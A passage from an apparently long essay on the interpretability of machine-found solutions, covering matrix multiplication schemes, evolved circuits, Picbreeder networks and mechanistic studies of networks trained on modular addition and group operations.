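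Laderman's scheme took much longer to explain. For 41 years, mathematicians could verify it but had no good account of where it came from. Laderman wrote that he had solved the equations by hand and would describe his method in a later paper, but Heule and colleagues believe he never wrote it. They credit Alexandre Sedoglavic with the first convincing derivation, in 2017, which builds Laderman's scheme from Strassen's.

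Perminov's collection has coefficients, ranks and a script that verifies every scheme, but no derivations. Some of the schemes may have short explanations that nobody has looked for. But if it took 41 years to explain the most famous one, people are unlikely to explain tens of thousands individually. They would need an explanation that covered many schemes at once.

AlphaTensor also searched for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes, extended it to every size and proved that the resulting algorithm works. I think this is the best evidence here that people can interpret machine-found schemes, because they used what they had understood to write algorithms that the search had not produced.

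Proofs that a scheme uses the fewest possible products can also be easier to check than to explain. Tomar's argument narrows the ways of building a 22-product scheme to 75,327,600 candidate sets, and a computer then rules out every one. AI tools helped find the proof. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified two versions of it, each taking roughly half a million processor-hours. The check gives good reason to believe that 22 products are not enough, but it doesn't provide a short explanation of why.

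In November 2026, OpenAI published a much broader claim, that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. An unnamed internal model wrote the proof. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, the Lean check covers only algorithms that don't use division, and independent experts have not yet reviewed the paper. Kasanmascheff mentions a competing claim that the exponent is 2.

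Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step in the proof may be another breakthrough. The step gives a new lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to tell whether a list contains duplicates. OpenAI had not announced this result. Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and said it was unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed the step's importance before publication.

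## Evolved circuits and evolved images

Unlike a matrix multiplication scheme, which gives the same results on any computer, an evolved design may work properly only on the device on which it evolved. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and makes the next generation by copying the better ones with random changes (mutations), often combining parts of two parents. The results depend on how researchers set up the search. They range from a circuit that nobody has fully explained to image-generating neural networks in which changing a single weight opens and closes a skull's mouth.

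### A circuit that told two tones apart

In 1996, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells and connections that software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz square wave from a 10 kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

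An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and used only a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner. A cell takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass on a signal, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the tones. Earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, had failed. Scoring the average voltage rewarded small improvements, much as STOKE's cost function gives partial credit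 for each correct bit.

The best random circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at 0 or 1 without harming the circuit's performance. The circuit needed 32 cells, including some with no path of connections to the output. Fixing an unconnected cell in one corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another severely damaged performance, even though the result of its function was not sent anywhere. A popular retelling, sowbug's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2012), is more dramatic than Thompson's own account. It puts the number of cells at 37 and claims that disabling any one of five disconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones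 apart.

The circuit's performance also depended on where it ran. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit did worse on a different chip of the same model.

The circuit worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range of temperatures that the population was exposed to during evolution. But at 43°C, the output occasionally dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kilohertz tone, and at 23.5°C it occasionally jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kilohertz tone.

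### What later analysis explained

Later tests showed that the circuit measures the length of each high pulse in the input. Each pulse lasts half a cycle, which is 0.5 milliseconds for the slower tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the faster one. The output changes only after a pulse ends, and it responds correctly even to a single pulse, although the circuit had been scored only on continuous tones.

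The feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse. Researchers measured the chip's power consumption and tapped signals in every loop, but found no activity during the rest of the pulse. Yet the output reaches the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. Some property of the chip must therefore record the pulse's length while no gates are switching.

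When the pulse ends, one group of cells begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Other cells turn this difference into a steady output. The researchers understood this stage well enough to simulate it, and the simulation explained how the unconnected cells affect the circuit. Those cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays on these paths in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

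They could not explain how the chip records the pulse's length. They guessed that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge during the pulse. Neither a digital simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart.

The circuit is therefore partly interpretable. "It measures the last high pulse" is a short description that predicts its response to new inputs. The analysis also showed that every pulse resets the gates to the same state, so the circuit is unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation. But the 1,800 bits don't fully describe the circuit, because the same bits produce different behaviour on different chips. Olah's argument that people can understand programs through their code assumes that the code determines the behaviour. Here, an analyst with only the bits could not have worked out what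 the circuit would do.

### Circuits that matched patents

John Koza used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, including ones that give instructions for building a circuit. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) lists 76 results by various researchers that meet at least one of eight criteria. One criterion is that the result was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention or could be patented today. Others include doing well in a competition against people and solving a problem of "indisputable difficulty". These criteria concern what a result achieves, and many of the 76 results may have unfamiliar structures.

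The bibliography entry for Koza's *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* gives the number of reinvented patents as 28. But a result could count as a match either by infringing the patent, meaning that it used the design the patent claims, or by doing the same job with a different design. An earlier list of 36 results included 21 that matched patents, 11 by infringing them and 10 without infringing. By 2010, Koza was writing that most of the results that duplicated a patented invention's function were new solutions. Only the infringing designs are good evidence of familiar structure, since the others match the patents only in function.

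One of the clearest matches is the ladder filter that George Campbell patented in 1917. A low-pass filter lets slow oscillations through and blocks fast ones. At frequency f, an inductor of size L and a capacitor of size C oppose a current by

2πfL and 1/(2πfC)

respectively. If the frequency is ten times as high, the inductor opposes the current ten times as much and the capacitor only a tenth as much. An inductor in the signal's path therefore holds back fast oscillations, and a capacitor connected to ground drains them away. Repeating the pair produces a ladder, which separates fast from slow more sharply.

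A search limited to these two components can be expected to arrive at a ladder. But Koza and his colleagues' work on filters also produced designs that Otto Zobel had patented in 1925 and Wilhelm Cauer in the 1930s. The results were familiar, but they were not all the same design.

The researchers had also given the search a lot of help. Koza notes that many of the results came from programs that used the representations engineers in the field normally use. A search that can combine only inductors and capacitors will produce something an engineer can at least draw. The effect is stronger for another result on the list, a 16-step sorting network for seven items, which Koza matches to a 1962 patent. A search that can only arrange compare-and-swap steps can produce only sorting networks.

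Koza's group tested analogue circuits in a simulator, which ruled out designs like Thompson's. In a standard circuit simulation, a component that isn't connected to the rest of the circuit can't affect the output, and a design behaves the same way every time. Evolution in a simulator therefore can't use the quirks of a particular chip.

However, the components don't determine how to connect them. Campbell had to invent the ladder even though inductors and capacitors already existed, so its rediscovery is still some evidence for the familiarity claim. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the list contains only successes that somebody recognised. In MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001), Koza says that his experiments had probably already produced inventions nobody had thought of, but that finding them would require an expert to go through tens of thousands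 of candidates. Checking for designs that someone has already patented is much easier.

### The same picture from two networks

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated and combined them to produce 15 more. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. There was no overall target, and people often changed their plans when something interesting appeared.

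A small neural network drew each picture. For every point, it took the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre, and gave the colour as its output. Some neurons applied functions that suit regular patterns, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

which has the same value at x and −x. Anything computed from g(x) and y alone is therefore the same on the left and right. The networks started small, and some mutations added neurons or connections.

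In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rearranged each into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. For each one, they then took a network with the same layers but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same picture. The trained networks' pictures look almost identical to the originals.

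Because the only inputs are positions in the picture, one can draw any neuron's activation as an image. In the bred skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the neurons show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the left and right sides of the image don't match until the output.

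Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the bred skull network, one weight changes how wide the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning and usually destroys the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but published the full set for all three pictures.

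Kumar and colleagues call the structure of the trained copies a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one feature, such as the pattern shared by both sides of the skull, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. For example, one weight changes both the apple's stem and its colour. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which represents each feature once and keeps separate features apart. They compare the fractured kind to spaghetti code and the unified kind to clean, modular software.

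A trained network might be as orderly as a bred one but store its features in combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew the activations along the directions in which they varied most, but the patterns became only slightly more regular. They also changed weights along random directions, which is like changing one weight after a random rotation. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one fell into disorder. The disorder also remained in networks that used only the function max(0, x), so the unusual functions did not cause it.

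This is strong evidence against expecting gradient descent to find a readable structure just because one exists. The bred network's weights fit the trained skull network's layers and draw the picture perfectly, so the trained network could have reached them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs as equivalent in their outputs but different when one intervenes on them. Relabelling neurons can't remove this difference, so the two skull networks don't share a computational structure.

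The experiment is less informative about networks that have to generalise. Kumar and colleagues trained each copy on every pixel of a 256 × 256 image, so there were no unseen pixels on which a disorderly solution could fail. The argument that success on new inputs favours short programs therefore doesn't apply. They acknowledge that one network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry as a general rule, and they leave that experiment to others.

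Their evidence about large models is weaker. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums, but a single procedure sensitive to irrelevant words could make the same mistakes.

### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th generations, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent, by contrast, optimised for the finished picture from the start.

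Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, give the architecture a larger role. When they kept the wiring of a bred network but randomised most of its weights, gradient descent sometimes produced partly symmetric neurons. They also got more orderly networks by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retraining the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Removing the same number of weights in other ways did not have this effect, and the results got worse if the network had a few layers too many or too few.

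To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures, while their own method always scored above 0. But a weight that hardly affects the picture also counts towards the score, so a high score doesn't show that the weights control meaningful features.

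Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly developed visibly more regular patterns. On a task in modular arithmetic, which uses only remainders, the fastest version generalised after about a twelfth as many training steps as usual, not counting the second network's steps.

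Sheppard and colleagues, who include Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the researchers behind the original comparison, now think that open-ended search may not be necessary. Their constraint also sped up learning on the arithmetic task, which is some evidence against the objection that readability constraints make networks worse. But they judged the butterfly network's regularity by eye, and faster generalisation doesn't show that people can read the arithmetic network.

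If orderly structure makes networks easier to change, it should also help them learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests this by training networks alternately on different pictures. One test uses a version of the skull designed not to fit the bred network's structure. If the explanation is right, bred and trained networks should both forget in that test.

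### What differed between the searches

| | Building blocks | Where candidates ran | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Chip cells, with feedback loops and no clock | Real chip | One fixed task |
| Koza's filters | Standard electrical components | Simulator | A fixed specification in each run |
| Picbreeder networks | Neurons with symmetric and repeating functions | Software | Users' changing choices |
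| Trained copies | The same kinds of neurons | Software | One fixed picture |

Thompson and Koza both used fixed tasks, so a fixed task alone can't explain why Thompson's circuit was so strange. Their searches differed in the building blocks and the role of physics, and it isn't possible to tell from the results how much each contributed. Physics does explain why Thompson's circuit depended on its chip. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit relying on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. A circuit that scored well would be more reliable, but it could still have a structure no engineer had seen before.

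The bred and trained skull networks had the same kinds of neurons and no physical device to exploit, so neither factor can explain the difference between them. They differed in their targets, but also in the search method and in whether the network could grow. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that separates some of these factors. It ran Picbreeder's evolutionary method without human users, with fixed Picbreeder images as targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that replacing gradient descent with evolution is not enough to remove the difference, though a larger network isn't necessarily fractured. Other researchers have evolved networks for a fixed task while penalising connections.

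Picbreeder's users chose which pictures to breed, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about optimisation in general. They did not examine the networks, but people like symmetry, so their choices probably favoured networks that produced it easily. They also saw each network's mutated offspring. If most mutations ruined the picture, few of the offspring would be worth choosing, so breeding indirectly favoured networks in which small changes had orderly effects. Kumar and colleagues measured much the same property when they changed one weight at a time.

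Training on a fixed picture involves no such selection, and neither do the compilers and superoptimisers in the earlier cases, which score a program only on its behaviour and the resources it uses. A program that has gone through many changes of purpose may therefore be more likely to have readable parts than one optimised for a single specification. The direct comparison so far covers only three pictures.

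## Neural networks trained on modular addition

Kumar and colleagues trained networks to draw a skull, and the training data included every pixel of the picture, so a disorderly solution did not hurt the networks' performance. Arithmetic allows a harder test, because researchers can leave some sums out of the training data and check whether the trained network gets them right.

In modular addition, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so (5 + 4) mod 7 is 2. The numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network receives each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

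In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition. Their main network used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and they trained it on 30 per cent of these. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues had reported it in 2022.

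### The clock method

After the jump, the network adds numbers by adding angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and give each number a the angle 2πka/p. With k = 1, the numbers sit in order round a circle, and with k = 2 each step covers twice the angle. The network holds the cosine and sine of this angle in the symbol's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. With w = 2πk/p, two identities from school trigonometry give the angle of the sum:

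cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn changes neither the cosine nor the sine, so a + b and its remainder have the same angle, and the network needs no separate step for wrapping round. It then scores each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a prime p and any k from 1 to p − 1, this reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer.

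Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. The two angles are about 257° and 206°, with cosines −0.22 and −0.90 and sines −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97. These belong to an angle of 103°, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The first row of this table gives the resulting scores, and the other rows add further frequencies:

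| Frequencies | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1, 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer can score only slightly higher than the next-best answers. For p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap because all the waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

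Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over these five explained 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. Deleting any one of them from the scores made the network much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent. They also found simple wave formulas for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The network's method is therefore interpretable in a strong sense, because a few lines of trigonometry can replace most of the network.

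Knowing the five frequencies also let the researchers track how the method developed during training. The network memorised the training sums in roughly the first 1,400 passes. The clock method then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded, so someone tracking accuracy alone would have dated the method thousands of passes too late.

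### Why training gives up the table

A memorised table already answers every training sum correctly, so it is not obvious why training should replace it. The explanation that Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* depends on weight decay, a penalty for large weights:

loss = error term + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Larger weights can keep reducing the error term by widening the gap between the right answer's score and the others, but they also increase the weight penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When two circuits in a network both answer the training sums correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss by strengthening the more efficient one and letting the other shrink.

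A table needs more weight for every extra example it stores, but a general rule does not, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical number of examples. Above that number, the network eventually uses the rule instead of the table. If it also learns the rule more slowly than the table, the result is grokking.

This account predicted, in a case nobody had tested, that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough set of sums. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums, then continued with only a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move this threshold, as the account also predicts. Close to the threshold, at least 6 of 200 newly trained networks showed a delayed rise to only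 middling accuracy.

The result supports the argument that training favours compact solutions, if compactness is measured by the size of the weights rather than program length. It also limits that argument, because with few examples a lookup table needs smaller weights than the rule, so training favours the table. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

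### Why the rule uses waves

Efficiency explains why a network would learn a general rule instead of memorising a table of answers, but a general rule need not involve cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that the best solutions for one kind of network must use them.

For a given sum, the margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any sum, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. As the weight penalty becomes very weak, the margin of the networks with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest possible, so one can learn about these networks by working out what a network with the largest margin looks like.

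The proof covers networks with one layer of neurons that square their input instead of applying max(0, x). Each neuron adds

(uₐ + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of weights with one entry per number. The square contains the product 2uₐv_b, and products of cosines are what the clock method needs. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, in any network that reaches the largest margin, every neuron's weights are waves of a single frequency:

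uₐ = λ cos(2πka/p + θ₁), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ₂), w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ₁ + θ₂)

Each neuron uses a single frequency because this maximises its contribution to the average margin. That contribution depends on the product of three wave heights, one each from u, v and w, while the limit on the weights applies to their squares. A frequency that gets a share s of the squared weight therefore contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). Splitting the squared weight evenly between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 71 per cent of what one frequency would give.

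As in de Groote's theorem about multiplying two-by-two matrices, the quantity being optimised is enough to determine the structure. Other solutions get every sum right without using such waves, but their margins are smaller. However, the proof applies only to networks whose neurons square their input, and it relies on an unusual measure of the weights' size. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with max(0, x) and ordinary weight decay, most neurons used approximately, but not exactly, a single frequency.

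The optimal network also uses every frequency, which for p = 113 means 56 rather than five. This is probably because every wrong answer then gets the same low score, as in the last row of the table above, where all three frequencies are used. In later experiments, one-layer networks learned all the frequencies when they received the symbols directly. Networks with trainable embeddings or a second layer of neurons learned only a handful, and the researchers who found this don't know why.

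The proof explains why waves appear better than it explains which ones a particular network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network with favourable starting weights come to dominate during training. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports waves in a quite different design, recurrent networks, which take in their inputs one after another.

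### The pizza method

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues described an alternative to the clock method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The clock method requires the network to multiply cosines, which a transformer can do with attention because the weights it gives the embeddings depend on the inputs. The researchers trained transformers with p = 59 and fixed the attention in some of them, so that these could only add the two embeddings before passing them to the neurons.

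These networks still put the numbers on circles, but they worked with the point halfway between a and b. The coordinates of that point are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. It can do so without multiplying, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and

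|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which turns half the angle of the sum into the full angle. The score for answer c comes out at approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first doesn't depend on c, so it never changes which answer wins, but it weakens the result when a and b lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint falls near the centre. Three sums that all equal 2 when p = 7 show the difference, again with k = 1:

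| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this as a test, measuring how far the right answer's score was independent of a − b on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. In another test, they changed each embedding slightly and compared the effects on the scores. The pizza method adds the two embeddings, so it should respond in the same way to a change in either, while the clock method generally should not. The similarity was 99 per cent in the first network and 33 per cent in the second.

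As attention strength increased between these extremes, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some seemed to use both methods at once. Every network in the comparison answered all the held-out sums correctly, but the training data did not determine which method a network used.

Methods other than clock and pizza were also possible. Only about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers passed the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of the successful deeper ones. Some of the other embeddings lay along a line or on a curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later, so the finding of two methods partly reflects which networks they chose to explain.

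### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They model the algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which a number can be identified from its remainders for several smaller divisors. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A program could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

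A neuron that follows a wave can detect, at least approximately, whether the answer has a particular remainder. When the modulus is 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. It can detect that the answer is a multiple of six, but not which one. A modulus of 67 is prime and has no such exact groups, but a wave of frequency 11 still almost repeats every six numbers. If its height is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate group, and several frequencies together identify it.

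This description would be of little interest if it fitted any network at all, but it leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the modulus is n and a network uses m frequencies drawn at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 113 and thirteen for n = 1,000,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, across moduli of very different sizes.

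The comparison with the theorem is looser than its name suggests. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use exact remainders whenever the modulus had factors. The networks did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide it. The researchers then widened the idea of a group to cover both kinds. Blass and colleagues' point about sorting exam papers applies here, because any two methods match if they are described loosely enough. The logarithmic prediction makes this level of description useful.

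A follow-up paper from December 2025 makes a stronger claim, about the representations themselves. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that the input to a typical first-layer neuron, before max(0, x) applies, has the form

cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

The inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency together trace out a flat disc if φ₁ = φ₂ in each neuron. This is the same disc that the pizza method's midpoints form. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the inputs trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which can be flattened into the disc. Neither case produces the clock's single circle at this stage.

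The researchers then looked at hundreds of trained networks. Those with ordinary attention, which were supposed to be clocks, had discs almost identical to those of the pizza networks. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published also had these discs. Its neurons responded more strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, the kind of dependence on a − b that was supposed to identify a pizza. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, formed a torus.

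This is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp. The earlier measurements still stand, however, and a network whose scores respond so differently to its two inputs must differ from a pizza network somewhere after the embeddings. The two replies also come from largely the same research group, and the later one starts from circular embeddings and simple waves, so it is a poor guide to networks whose embeddings form lines or curves.

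| Level of description | What happens across networks |
|---|---|
| Neurons follow waves, which together single out the answer | Nearly all the networks examined in the 2025 papers agree |
| Shape formed by the first layer's inputs | Disc or torus, depending mainly on the architecture |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Varies with the random starting weights |

Some of the variation in frequencies is only relabelling. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero d keeps correct sums correct but changes each wave's frequency. For a prime p, any two networks that used a single frequency in the same way would therefore be equivalent up to relabelling. Networks that use five frequencies need not be equivalent, because the 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56 still leave 68,211 different sets after relabelling.

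Networks trained on modular addition tend to converge on the same method, as programs for multiplying two-by-two matrices do, but their exact solutions vary, as they do for three-by-three matrices. An analyst who has understood one network knows what to look for in the next, but still has to measure its frequencies.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining operations from a group, which is a set of reversible operations where doing any two in sequence is equivalent to a single operation in the set. The rotations that leave a regular polygon with p sides looking the same form a group, and combining them is equivalent to addition modulo p. The 120 ways of rearranging five items also form a group, but the order in which two rearrangements are done can change the result.

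Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two members of a group and proposed that they all use the same algorithm. It assigns each member a a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by

tr[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)]

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. This is largest when c = ab, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. If the matrices are rotations, the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock method is a special case.

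Most groups have several suitable families of matrices, known as representations. For the group of rearrangements of five items, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the main network's scores. Networks varied between runs in which representations they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that networks share a general method but differ in its details.

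In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements and reached a different conclusion. According to McCracken and colleagues, who describe the training conditions as identical, Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, which are groupings like the remainder classes above. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first item to third place. A network can find the answer by testing which cosets contain it and identifying the rearrangement those cosets share, without multiplying any matrices.

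The two accounts could fit the same weights because cosets and matrices are closely related. A rearrangement of five items can be written as a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3 of column 1 if the first item moves to third place. Multiplying two of these tables gives the table for one rearrangement followed by the other, so the tables form a representation. The rearrangements that move the first item to third place also form a coset, and that single entry shows whether a rearrangement belongs to it. Showing that a network's weights are built from representations therefore doesn't settle what the network does with them. Morwani and colleagues' extension of their margin proof to groups doesn't settle this either. For rearrangements of up to five items, it ties each neuron to one representation.

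Wilson Wu and colleagues tested both accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets describe the networks for every group, but their own experiments cover only modular addition. They rely on Stander and colleagues for rearrangements, and the groups in between remain untested.

The dispute is a reason for caution about relying on familiar structures. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a precise algorithm, checked it against the weights and deleted parts of the network to confirm it, but other researchers still interpreted similar networks differently.

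### How familiar the methods were

None of the networks analysed here adds modulo 113 the way a programmer would, by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. That method depends on knowing the order of the numbers, and the networks receive only unordered symbols. The networks also have to score every possible answer, and waves are much better suited to that than subtraction.

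The clock method uses old mathematics. It amounts to multiplying complex numbers on a circle, and engineers routinely learn Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. But this use of the mathematics was new enough to surprise people. Morwani and colleagues call the findings "unexpected and intriguing", Zhong and colleagues describe the pizza method as previously undescribed, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier account of their algorithm for groups. A list of methods for modular addition compiled in 2022 would probably have included none of these, although most of the mathematical tools they use were already known.

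The raw embeddings in the main network are lists of 128 numbers with no obvious pattern. After a Fourier transform, almost everything falls on six frequencies, five of which matter. Recognising this structure therefore depended on what the analyst knew, and someone unfamiliar with Fourier analysis could have studied the same weights for a long time without seeing it.

The familiar circular embeddings could also mislead. An analyst is likely to notice them first, but both the clock and pizza methods have them, so an analyst who looked no further would have mistaken the pizza method for the clock method. A test on a − b was needed to reveal a problem with the clock interpretation. These networks were also small and trained on a single task, whereas language models learn arithmetic along with many other things.

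## Networks limited in neurons or in connections

The main modular addition network had 512 neurons and needed only five frequencies, so it had more than enough neurons. A language model has to deal with people, places, grammar, code and much else, and probably has many more properties to represent than it has neurons. Training then makes properties share neurons, which makes the neurons hard to read. Limiting connections instead has roughly the opposite effect.

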